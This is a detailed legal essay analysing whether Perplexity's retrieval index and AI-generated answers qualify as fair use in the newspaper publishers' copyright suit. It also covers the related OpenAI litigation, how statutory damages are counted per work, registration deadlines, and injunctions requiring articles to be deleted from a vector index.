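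Google copied whole books so that people could find which ones contained the words they searched for. The Second Circuit called this highly transformative because the index gave people information about the books without letting them read them. Perplexity's best argument for its own index is that it also copies whole texts to find the relevant ones, and that no user browses the stored copies. OpenAI, which is defending ChatGPT's web browsing in the same courthouse, makes a similar point. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites a recent Second Circuit decision that approves of copying for a valuable public service "without allowing public access to the copy".

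The publishers can reply that Google's index led people to a book, while Perplexity's supplies text to a language model that writes a replacement for the article. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether Failla treats the index and the answers as one use or two. The judges in *Google* considered the search function and the snippets separately. In *TVEyes*, Fox challenged only the clips that customers could watch, not the searchable database. If Failla also considers the two separately, the index has a good chance of qualifying as fair use.

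She could also decide that storing an article is just the first step in answering questions with it, in which case the index would be fair use only if the answers were. This second view seems to fit the product better, because Perplexity's users encounter its index mainly through the answers, whereas people could search Google Books and then go to a library.

OpenAI has made the argument that Perplexity needs to defend its answers as fair use. It says that newspapers report the news to engage readers, while "Browse", ChatGPT's web browsing feature, is a research tool that extracts facts from pages and writes an original response with links. OpenAI relies on cases such as *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), where a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. An appeals court in California held that the copying was fair because the company had no other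 way to reach the unprotected parts of the code. An AI system likewise has to copy an article to process it.

The publishers' best authority is *Meltwater*. Meltwater searched the web for its customers' keywords and sent them the headline, opening words and a short extract of each matching article. It called itself a search engine, but Judge Cote found that its customers clicked through to the Associated Press stories in the suit only about 0.08% of the time. She concluded that Meltwater was a news clipping service with the same purpose as the stories it copied. The publishers can make the same argument about Perplexity, which told people to "Skip the Links".

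*TVEyes* helps the publishers too. The Second Circuit found the service "somewhat" transformative because it let users conveniently find a clip among thousands of hours of television, but still rejected its fair use defense. Perplexity also saves people time, but it needs to show that it does more than that.

Some of Perplexity's answers plainly serve a new purpose. If someone asks which of five cities has raised bus fares most since 2020, there may be no article that says so, and Perplexity's system has to combine information from several. But when someone asks what the Journal reported this morning about a merger, the answer serves the same purpose as the article. A judge could therefore find a new purpose in many of Perplexity's answers, but not in the ones the publishers are most likely to sue over.

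### The articles and the amount taken

The second factor, the nature of the work, helps Perplexity a little with both the index and the answers, because news articles are published and mostly factual. OpenAI makes the same argument in its own case, where it is easier to make for some of the works, such as a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. The argument is weaker for a sports column, which has more opinion and style. The Second Circuit also gives the argument little weight. In *TVEyes* it rejected the idea that others may freely redistribute news reports because they are factual, and in *Google* it noted that this factor rarely decides a case.

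Storing complete articles in the index, as Perplexity may have done, doesn't necessarily count against it under the third factor, the amount copied. Google copied complete books and won, since a search engine can't find a word it hasn't copied. The Second Circuit thought the amount a company copies internally matters less than the amount it shows to the public.

The publishers could use OpenAI's account of Browse against Perplexity. OpenAI says that in more than 96% of the instances in which news publishers accuse Browse of copying, Browse received only a short snippet from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and never requested the page. If an answer engine can work like that, Perplexity may not need its own store of complete articles. Perplexity would answer that Bing can supply snippets only because Microsoft has indexed the pages, so someone has to keep copies. That is a fair reply, but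 it doesn't settle how much of each article Perplexity has to keep, or for how long.

The comparison with Google helps Perplexity much less with the answers than with the index. Google designed its snippets so that nobody could piece a book together from them. Each was about an eighth of a page, a search showed no more than three from a book, and Google permanently blocked some parts of every book. After weeks of trying, the authors' researchers got at most 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. Google also switched snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a single snippet might be all that a person wanted. The same might be true of a news report, because reporters put the main points in the first few sentences.

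The services that lost gave their users more of the original works. Meltwater's excerpts made up between 4.5% and 61% of the Associated Press articles. TVEyes' ten-minute clips were longer than most news segments, so customers could usually watch the whole segment they wanted. Perplexity can point to its guardrails against long copies, but they did not prevent a long copy of the Mets column.

In a similar dispute, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated text from the news publishers' works, or 0.00012%. The opposing experts found similar or lower rates. That figure doesn't apply to Perplexity, because the two companies have different safeguards and people ask ChatGPT for recipes, computer code and much else unrelated to the news, which lowers the rate. A similar search of Perplexity's logs would be a much better guide.

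### Which lost readers count

The fourth factor concerns harm to the market for the work. In *Google*, the Second Circuit limited what counts as harm. It gave the example of a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography might supply the date, and the biographer might lose a sale. The court said this loss usually doesn't count, because copyright doesn't protect the date.

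OpenAI argues that *Google* rules out the publishers' complaint about Browse, and Perplexity can make the same argument about its own answers. If people stop visiting the Journal's website because they got the facts from Perplexity, the Journal loses readers but suffers no harm that copyright law recognises. This is Perplexity's best argument on the fourth factor. It also limits the use of traffic studies, including the randomised experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks to websites, because click counts don't separate the effect of facts from that of copied prose.

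Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of every 1,000 people with a question would open a newspaper's article if no AI system answered them. If they first read a list of bare facts, 20 still open it, and if they first read a close paraphrase, 18 do. The newspaper loses 32 visits to the close paraphrase, but it would have lost 30 to a lawful list of facts. On a strict reading of *Google*, only the two additional lost visits count as harm.

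Researchers could measure the difference by randomly assigning readers to receive one of the two kinds of answer and comparing how often each group visits the publishers' sites. The publishers would object to the subtraction, because Perplexity's system gave people the paraphrase, not the lawful list. They could point out that neither *Meltwater* nor *TVEyes* involved this calculation, although the customers in both cases presumably wanted the facts.

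The publishers can cite *Hachette* to argue harm without exact figures. In that case, the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, scanned printed books and lent the scans for free, normally one loan at a time for each printed copy held. Its experts said this had not hurt sales, and the book publishers produced no sales data of their own. The Second Circuit was still not persuaded by the experts, reasoning that complete free copies would obviously replace paid ones if the practice became widespread.

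Dow Jones and NYP Holdings can make the same argument about answers like the Mets column. It works less well for a short paraphrase that draws on a dozen sources, because such an answer may not replace any one of them. In the OpenAI litigation, Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the news publishers' sites. The publishers in that case reply that the AI companies must prove there was no harm, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. They add that Microsoft's records show a lower click-through rate from its chatbot, Copilot, than from ordinary Bing searches, though the public version of their brief omits the figures.

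The index by itself doesn't take readers from anyone. Someone could steal the stored articles and publish them, but the Second Circuit considered a similar risk in *Google* and thought Google's security was good enough. The publishers therefore have to rely mostly on lost licence fees to show that the index harms them.

### The circularity objection to lost licence fees

Perplexity has a well-known objection to counting those fees. A company owes a licence fee only if its use is not fair, so a judge who counts the unpaid fee as harm, and then relies on that harm to decide that the use was not fair, has assumed the conclusion. A copyright owner can also name a price for any use, so on this reasoning the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

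The Second Circuit replied to this in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied academic journal articles for their own files. The journals' publishers rarely sold single articles, but a clearing house sold companies licences to photocopy them. The majority agreed that judges can't count every fee an owner might imagine, and said they would count only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". They found that the clearing house had created such a market. They also considered it less fair to copy without paying when there is an easy way to pay.

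Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he thought the reasoning was still circular. Companies bought photocopying licences because they believed they might need them, and the court was deciding whether they did. He had a point, since the majority's test prevents an owner from inventing a market for a lawsuit but still allows a court to count fees that companies pay only to avoid being sued.

The Second Circuit limited *Texaco* in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), where a publisher had printed small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band. The court held that an owner can't count lost fees from a transformative use, even if others have paid for similar uses. This makes the fourth factor depend on the first. The missing fees count if Perplexity's answers merely repackage the news, but not if the answers are transformative.

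*TVEyes* falls in between and may be the publishers' best precedent on this point. The Second Circuit found the clips somewhat transformative but still counted Fox's lost fees. It reasoned that customers' payments to TVEyes showed there was a market for searchable clips, and that TVEyes was using Fox's material in that market without paying. The publishers can make the same argument about Perplexity Pro. Perplexity can answer that its customers pay mainly for writing and research, which TVEyes didn't offer.

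The publishers can also cite existing deals, including News Corp's agreement with OpenAI and Perplexity's payments to publishers through Comet Plus. When CNN's suit began, Knobbe Martens asked whether the network's failed negotiations with Perplexity might persuade a judge to recognise a licensing market. Failed talks are weaker evidence than signed contracts because they show that both sides were interested but don't establish a price.

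The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that AI companies should not have to pay for training. But it adds in a footnote that publishers could sell, and have sold, access to "real-time, pay-walled, proprietary, and other content" whether or not training is fair use. This gives the publishers some useful support, because fresh articles behind a paywall are much of what the Journal has to sell to an answer engine.

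Perplexity could reply that paying for access is different from paying for permission to copy. A company might pay the Journal for a reliable feed of its articles, just as it pays for electricity, without conceding that it needs a copyright licence. The law professor Matthew Sag makes a related argument about training in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), where he maintains that licences which grant access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. The publishers' best evidence of a market would therefore be a contract under which an AI company paid to use articles that it could already read for free. Comet Plus comes fairly close, unless Perplexity set it up mainly to avoid more lawsuits.

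### What the decisions on AI training add

American judges have so far said much more about training than about retrieval. The AI decision closest to Perplexity's business is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. It trained the engine partly on memos that drew on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in Delaware, held that this was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* notes that he had refused in 2023 to decide the question without a trial.

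Ross's engine showed customers the court opinions and never the headnotes. The decision helps Dow Jones and NYP Holdings with their first count because Ross lost over hidden copies it had used to build a competing product. But Bibas noted that Ross's engine was not generative AI, and he did not have to consider a system that writes its own answers.

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, and Law360 listed the appeal as undecided in January 2026. Neither OpenAI's September brief in the news cases nor the government's cites a ruling on it, though a decision in Ross's favour would have helped both. A Third Circuit ruling would not bind Failla.

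In June 2025, two judges in California ruled on training with books, and both AI companies won on that issue. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "transformative—spectacularly so". But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup treated the library as a separate use and refused to excuse it just because some of the books were used for training. Anthropic later settled with the authors. Perplexity's index is also a permanent collection that needs its own justification, though Perplexity will say that it collected web pages, not pirated books. That reply is stronger for a free Post article than for a paywalled Journal article.

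In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had given him hardly any evidence of harm. He suggested that other authors could win with a theory of "market dilution", under which an AI system harms writers by flooding the market with competing work, even if it copies nobody's sentences. He thought that news might be especially vulnerable. The theory would help newspapers because it would let them avoid the rule about facts in *Google*. For the same reason it would be a large change in the law, and the Justice Department attacks it at length, arguing that work without substantial similarity to the original can't cause harm that copyright law recognises. Both California judges also refused to count lost fees for training licences, for reasons much like the circularity objection.

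These rulings apply only partly to Perplexity. Perplexity retrieves an article to tell users what it reported, which is not a developer's purpose in training a model on one. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not accuse Anthropic's models of producing infringing text, and Meta's models could repeat no more than about 50 words of the books in *Kadrey*. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings point to an entire column in Perplexity's output. It is also easier to pay for retrieval than for training, because a company can count each time its system uses an article, while nobody can say how much one article contributed to a trained model.

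The training cases still partly help Perplexity. They confirm that a company may copy complete works for an internal purpose if the purpose is different enough, and that judges should not condemn a whole system because it occasionally produces a bad output. But they don't establish that telling people the news is a different purpose from a newspaper's.

The US Copyright Office made a similar distinction in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when used to summarize or abridge the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when used to produce links. Much of what Perplexity does fits the first description, although its answers also include links.

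The Office's opinion does not bind any judge. In September 2026, the Justice Department told the court that the view of Shira Perlmutter, who led the Office when it released the report, deserved no deference. She was challenging her removal at the time. But the government was objecting to the report's support for market dilution, and it did not object to the passage about retrieval.

### The fair use motions against OpenAI and Microsoft

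Two of Judge Stein's rulings for OpenAI would help Perplexity on summaries and robots.txt, and he may be the first judge in the courthouse to decide whether retrieval is fair use. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news publishers that includes The New York Times each asked him to decide central issues in their dispute without a trial. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works. The Times's main argument, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), is that the companies copied its work on a large scale to build commercial substitutes for it.

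Most of the arguments concern training, but Stein has also been asked to rule on retrieval. OpenAI wants him to rule that Browse is fair use. The publishers call retrieval "grounding" and have asked for judgment on it against Microsoft only. According to PPC Land, their reason is that the issue isn't ready for decision against OpenAI until Stein has dealt with a pending request for sanctions. He could therefore rule on retrieval for one company and not the other, or decide only the questions about training.

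OpenAI also argues that publishers gave an implied licence for Browse's copying until they blocked its crawler, because OpenAI had announced the crawler in March 2023 and explained how to block it in robots.txt. The Times waited nearly a year to block it. Perplexity would find this defence harder to use. Judge Cote rejected a similar argument in *Meltwater*, but OpenAI says that she lacked expert evidence about robots.txt and wrongly assumed that the file had to admit or exclude all crawlers alike.

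Perplexity could make this argument only for copies made before a publisher objected, and Dow Jones and NYP Holdings objected no later than their July 2024 letter. The evidence of disguised visits would make the argument harder to defend even for earlier copies.

The US government filed its statement on 1 September, three days before the motions. The government supports OpenAI on training, which it considers important for national security and for competition with other countries. The statement doesn't discuss retrieval, so Perplexity can't cite it as an endorsement of answer engines. Sag observes that the government reaches its conclusion by separating training from model outputs. That separation helps an AI company whose outputs rarely copy anything. It both helps and hurts Perplexity, because the government also says that an output may not be transformative if it reconstructs an original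 work and distributes it.

The news publishers filed their opposition in October. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they accused the AI companies of wanting a world in which they could freely copy entire articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and organisations outside the litigation. The News/Media Alliance and ProPublica support the publishers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association support the AI companies.

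The brief most directly relevant to Perplexity comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. It asked Stein to treat retrieval differently from training (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Wikimedia thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Its position carries some weight because it is not asking for a general ban on unlicensed AI, though it has its own interest in the matter because Wikipedia's licence requires people who reuse its text to give credit. On 30 October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings but did not mention Wikimedia's (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

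Stein had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, when Hendrix said Stein would take up the question soon. A ruling that Browse is fair use would give Perplexity a recent and detailed precedent for its answers. It would help less with the index, because Browse relied on Bing's index and OpenAI did not have to justify building one for it. Failla could disagree with Stein on either point, but the losing side in each case could appeal to the Second Circuit, whose decision would bind both judges.

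## What the publishers could win

If Perplexity's fair use defence fails for any of the copying, Judge Failla and a jury will have to decide what the company must pay and what it must stop doing. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings set out their demands at the end of their original complaint. They want the court to:

- forbid Perplexity to copy their articles without permission;
- forbid it to answer questions using any index, database or website that holds all or part of their articles, including those of other companies;
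- make it destroy any index it created that contains the articles "in vectorized or any other format", or that it can't show it has purged of them;
- make it destroy its other copies, including those in its archive of past answers;
- stop it from using their trademarks in false attributions;
- award them damages, Perplexity's profits and their legal fees.

Before final judgment, a copyright owner must choose between its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, and statutory damages, which fall within a range set by Congress. The publishers would probably choose statutory damages, because lost readers are hard to prove and a fast-growing start-up like Perplexity may have no profits.

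On the trademark claim, the publishers ask for "statutory damages" of up to three times their losses. A judge can raise a trademark award to three times the actual damages, but statutory damages are available only for counterfeit marks. For dilution, they can get money only if Perplexity acted wilfully.

### One award for each work

Under 17 U.S.C. 504(c), statutory damages for copyright infringement run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, meaning that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. The publishers will rely on their July 2024 letter as proof that Perplexity knew of their objections. Perplexity can answer that it honestly believed its copying was fair use, and that no court had ruled that copying by an answer engine was not.

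A jury would choose the figure within the range. In Dow Jones and Perplexity's *[Proposed] Civil Case Management Plan and Scheduling Order* (2025), the two sides estimated that a jury trial would take 10 to 14 days.

The publishers ask for much more than one award per work, claiming in their complaint that "each individual electronic copy constitutes its own infringement subject to statutory damages". The statute doesn't support this, because it provides a single award for "all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". Wood (2010) noted in the Second Circuit's decision in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc* that the Copyright Act of 1909, which Congress replaced in 1976, did provide an award "for each infringement that was separate".

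Suppose Perplexity copied the Mets column into its index, the model's context window, an answer and its archive of answers. On the publishers' theory, they could recover up to $600,000 for those four copies, but the statute allows at most $150,000, even if a thousand more users had received the column.

If both counts concern the same works, the publishers therefore gain no extra statutory damages by winning on the outputs as well as the inputs. Evidence that Perplexity's answers often copied those works could still persuade a jury to choose a higher award within the statutory range.

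### What the 336 works are

Statutory damages for 336 works would range from $252,000 to $10.08 million, or up to $50.4 million if Perplexity infringed wilfully. If 100,000 articles each counted as a work, the range would be $75 million to $3 billion, or up to $15 billion for wilful infringement. The 100,000 figure is illustrative, but the publishers allege that Perplexity copied hundreds of thousands of articles.

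The 336 "copyrighted works" that Failla (2025) refers to in *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* are probably not single articles. The publishers describe the lists attached to their complaint as lists of registrations, and they say the Copyright Office registered the Mets column and the front-page Journal article "as part of" two of those registrations.

A newspaper can register a month of issues with one application and one fee, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Newspaper Issues*. If the 336 registrations each cover a month and are split evenly between the two newspapers, they cover 14 years of each. That would be roughly 9,000 issues in total, since the Journal prints six days a week and the Post seven.

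The number of registrations doesn't determine the number of awards. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes*, the Second Circuit quoted congressional reports saying that award amounts multiply with the number of works but not with "multiple registrations". Under the U.S. Copyright Office's rules, each newspaper issue in a group is a separate collective work, and the group as a whole is not a compilation for registration purposes. If the registrations are monthly, 336 is too low a count, and the choice is between counting issues and counting articles.

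| What counts as one work | Number | Minimum | Maximum if not wilful | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 336 | $252,000 | $10.08 million | $50.4 million |
| Newspaper issue | about 9,000 (estimate) | $6.75 million | $270 million | $1.35 billion |
| Article | 100,000 (illustration) | $75 million | $3 billion | $15 billion |

The publishers would have to prove that Perplexity infringed each work they want damages for. The three articles behind their sample answers come from three issues, which would bring between $2,250 and $450,000. They need the index snapshots to win much more than that. In its August motion against CNN, Perplexity (2026) again objected that CNN had given no facts for almost all of its copyrights.

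### Issues or articles

Whether each issue or each article counts as one work depends on section 504(c), which treats "all the parts of a compilation" as one work. A newspaper issue is a compilation because editors select and arrange the separate articles in it.

*Bryant* shows how much this rule can cost an owner. Two songwriters had made two albums, Songs for Dogs and Songs for Cats, with ten songs on each. A music wholesaler sold digital copies of the albums and of individual songs without permission. The songwriters wanted 40 awards, one for each of the 20 songs from each of two infringers. The Second Circuit allowed four, one per album from each infringer, and upheld a total of $2,400.

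Wood explained that the test was whether the owner had issued the works separately or as a unit. It made no difference that the wholesaler sold single songs, or that each song might have its own copyright. On that reasoning, the Journal's 31 July 2024 issue is one work, and Perplexity would owe a single award for it whether it copied one article or all of them.

But newspapers now also publish each article on its own web page, and *MP3tunes* gives the publishers an argument for counting each article separately. There, the Second Circuit allowed separate awards for songs that the record companies had issued as singles, "even if those songs were also made available on albums". *Another Tortured DMCA Online Safe Harbor Ruling*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes this passage, and Goldman thought it apparently reversed *Bryant*. The two decisions can both stand, though, because the test in *Bryant*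 was already how the owner issued the work.

The question is whether an online article is more like a single or a track on an album. The publishers can argue that they post articles one at a time and that many readers reach an individual article from a search result. Perplexity can reply that the Journal sells subscriptions to the whole site, not individual articles, and that the Copyright Office registers updates to news websites as collective works. Neither *Bryant* nor *MP3tunes* concerned a newspaper, so Failla could decide either way.

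The publishers also take a risk if they stress that they issue articles separately on the web, because Perplexity could then more easily argue that the print registrations don't cover those articles. A group registration of print issues covers an article only if the newspaper fully owns it and had not already published it elsewhere. News/Media Alliance's *Copyright Resource Center* says that the registration extends to articles that go online after the print edition, but many newspaper stories now go online first.

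The publishers could have smaller problems proving that they own freelance and syndicated pieces. When the Copyright Office created its group registration option for news websites, it noted that it would not examine each article and that the claimant would have to prove ownership (Federal Register, 2024).

Perplexity tried to move the case to California, where the rule might have been worse for it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, asks whether each part of a collection has economic value of its own, and news articles could well pass that test. The Second Circuit rejected the test in *Bryant*. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), the Ninth Circuit counted 2,700 photographs separately even though their owner had registered them as a group.

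### Registration dates

Some of the works may not qualify for statutory damages. Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, an owner can't get statutory damages or legal fees for an infringement that began before the work's registration took effect, unless the owner registered the work within three months of first publishing it.

News publishers need that exception because an answer engine may copy a story within hours of publication. A publisher that registers a month of issues at a time can't register the story before then. The Mets column ran on 23 June 2024, so its registration had to take effect by 23 September. A backlog at the Copyright Office would not delay the effective date, because a registration takes effect when the Office receives the application, the files and the fee.

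Newspapers once had little chance to miss the deadline because the Federal Register's *Group Registration of Newspapers* (2018) required them to apply within three months of the earliest issue in a group. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Newspapers* (2019) dropped that requirement after several newspaper publishers asked for a change. A newspaper can now register late, but it may lose statutory damages by doing so.

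Older issues should be safe if the publishers registered them before Perplexity launched in 2022. Recent issues are at greater risk, including any among the ten works that Failla let the publishers add during the case. Encyclopaedia Britannica may have a bigger problem, since most of its registrations took effect only in 2025. Owners who miss the deadline can still claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits, and ask for an injunction.

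### What an injunction would require

Even if the publishers prove infringement, they aren't automatically entitled to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show four things:

- it has suffered an injury that can't be repaired;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- an injunction is justified after weighing the hardship to each side;
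- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Second Circuit applied the same approach to copyright in 2010.

The publishers' evidence about licences supports their case on fair use but could work against them here. Perplexity can argue that if the publishers will sell this kind of access to OpenAI, money is adequate compensation. The publishers can reply that a licence lets them choose their customers and set conditions, and that lost subscribers are too hard to count for any payment to make up for them. The weakness of the traffic evidence would support that last argument, although it makes a loss harder to prove.

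The publishers would find it easier to get an injunction on their trademark claim than on their copyright claims. Since 2020, courts have presumed irreparable harm once a plaintiff proves a trademark violation, unless the defendant rebuts that presumption.

An injunction limited to the 336 registrations would do little for a daily newspaper, because its most valuable articles are those it has yet to write. Judges can go further where the infringement is likely to continue. In *Walt Disney v. Powell* (1990), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed an injunction that also protected Disney works outside the lawsuit. Failla could similarly forbid Perplexity from copying future issues or getting the articles from another company's index. She could not ordinarily make that company destroy its index, because it isn't a party to the case. She also could not use copyright law to stop Perplexity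 from reporting the facts in the articles.

### Deleting articles from an index

The Copyright Act lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies. The publishers want Perplexity to destroy a whole index if it can't show that it has "fully and permanently deleted" their work. That would be a severe penalty, since their articles are probably a tiny part of what the index holds. A judge may prefer to order Perplexity to delete the articles and prove that it did.

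Deleting the publishers' articles from a retrieval index is feasible because the index keeps its documents as separate records. A typical system splits an article into passages and stores each with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning and helps the system match it to a question. Engineers can look up every record from the Journal's web address and delete the text and vectors together. The publishers have good reason to mention vectors, because someone can sometimes reconstruct much of a short passage from its vector.

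Finding every copy would take more work. The same article may sit in the index under a licensee's address, in a backup or in a saved answer, so Perplexity would need to search by text as well as by address. It would also have to stop its crawlers from collecting the articles again. Perplexity could not destroy everything immediately, because the publishers in other suits need some of the same records as evidence.

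Removing an article from a trained model is much harder, because there is no separate record to delete. The surest method is to retrain the model without the article, which can be very expensive. "Unlearning" techniques cost less but are less reliable. Since this case is not about training, Perplexity will find it harder to argue that deletion would cause it great hardship.

### The Anthropic settlement as a comparison

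In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, so it came to roughly $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. That is four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

At $3,000 a work, Perplexity would pay about $1 million for 336 works, $27 million for 9,000 issues or $300 million for 100,000 articles. The total therefore depends more on how the court counts the works than on the exact amount it awards for each.

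The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic settled over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. After Judge Alsup's ruling, it had little hope of defending those copies at trial. Perplexity collected web pages, and no judge has rejected its fair use defence, so it should be able to settle for less per work. A news article is also much shorter than a book and loses its value sooner.

Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how registration can limit a claim. It covered only books registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. The second condition closely follows section 412. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files and paid authors for a small fraction of them, partly because many were duplicates.

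Dow Jones and Perplexity have discussed a settlement. Their representatives met in January 2025 and exchanged information. They later proposed hiring a private mediator after fact discovery closed, if talks became practical. The press has not reported an agreement. A settlement could include a licence for future articles, which would give the publishers a regular income and let Perplexity keep using their work.
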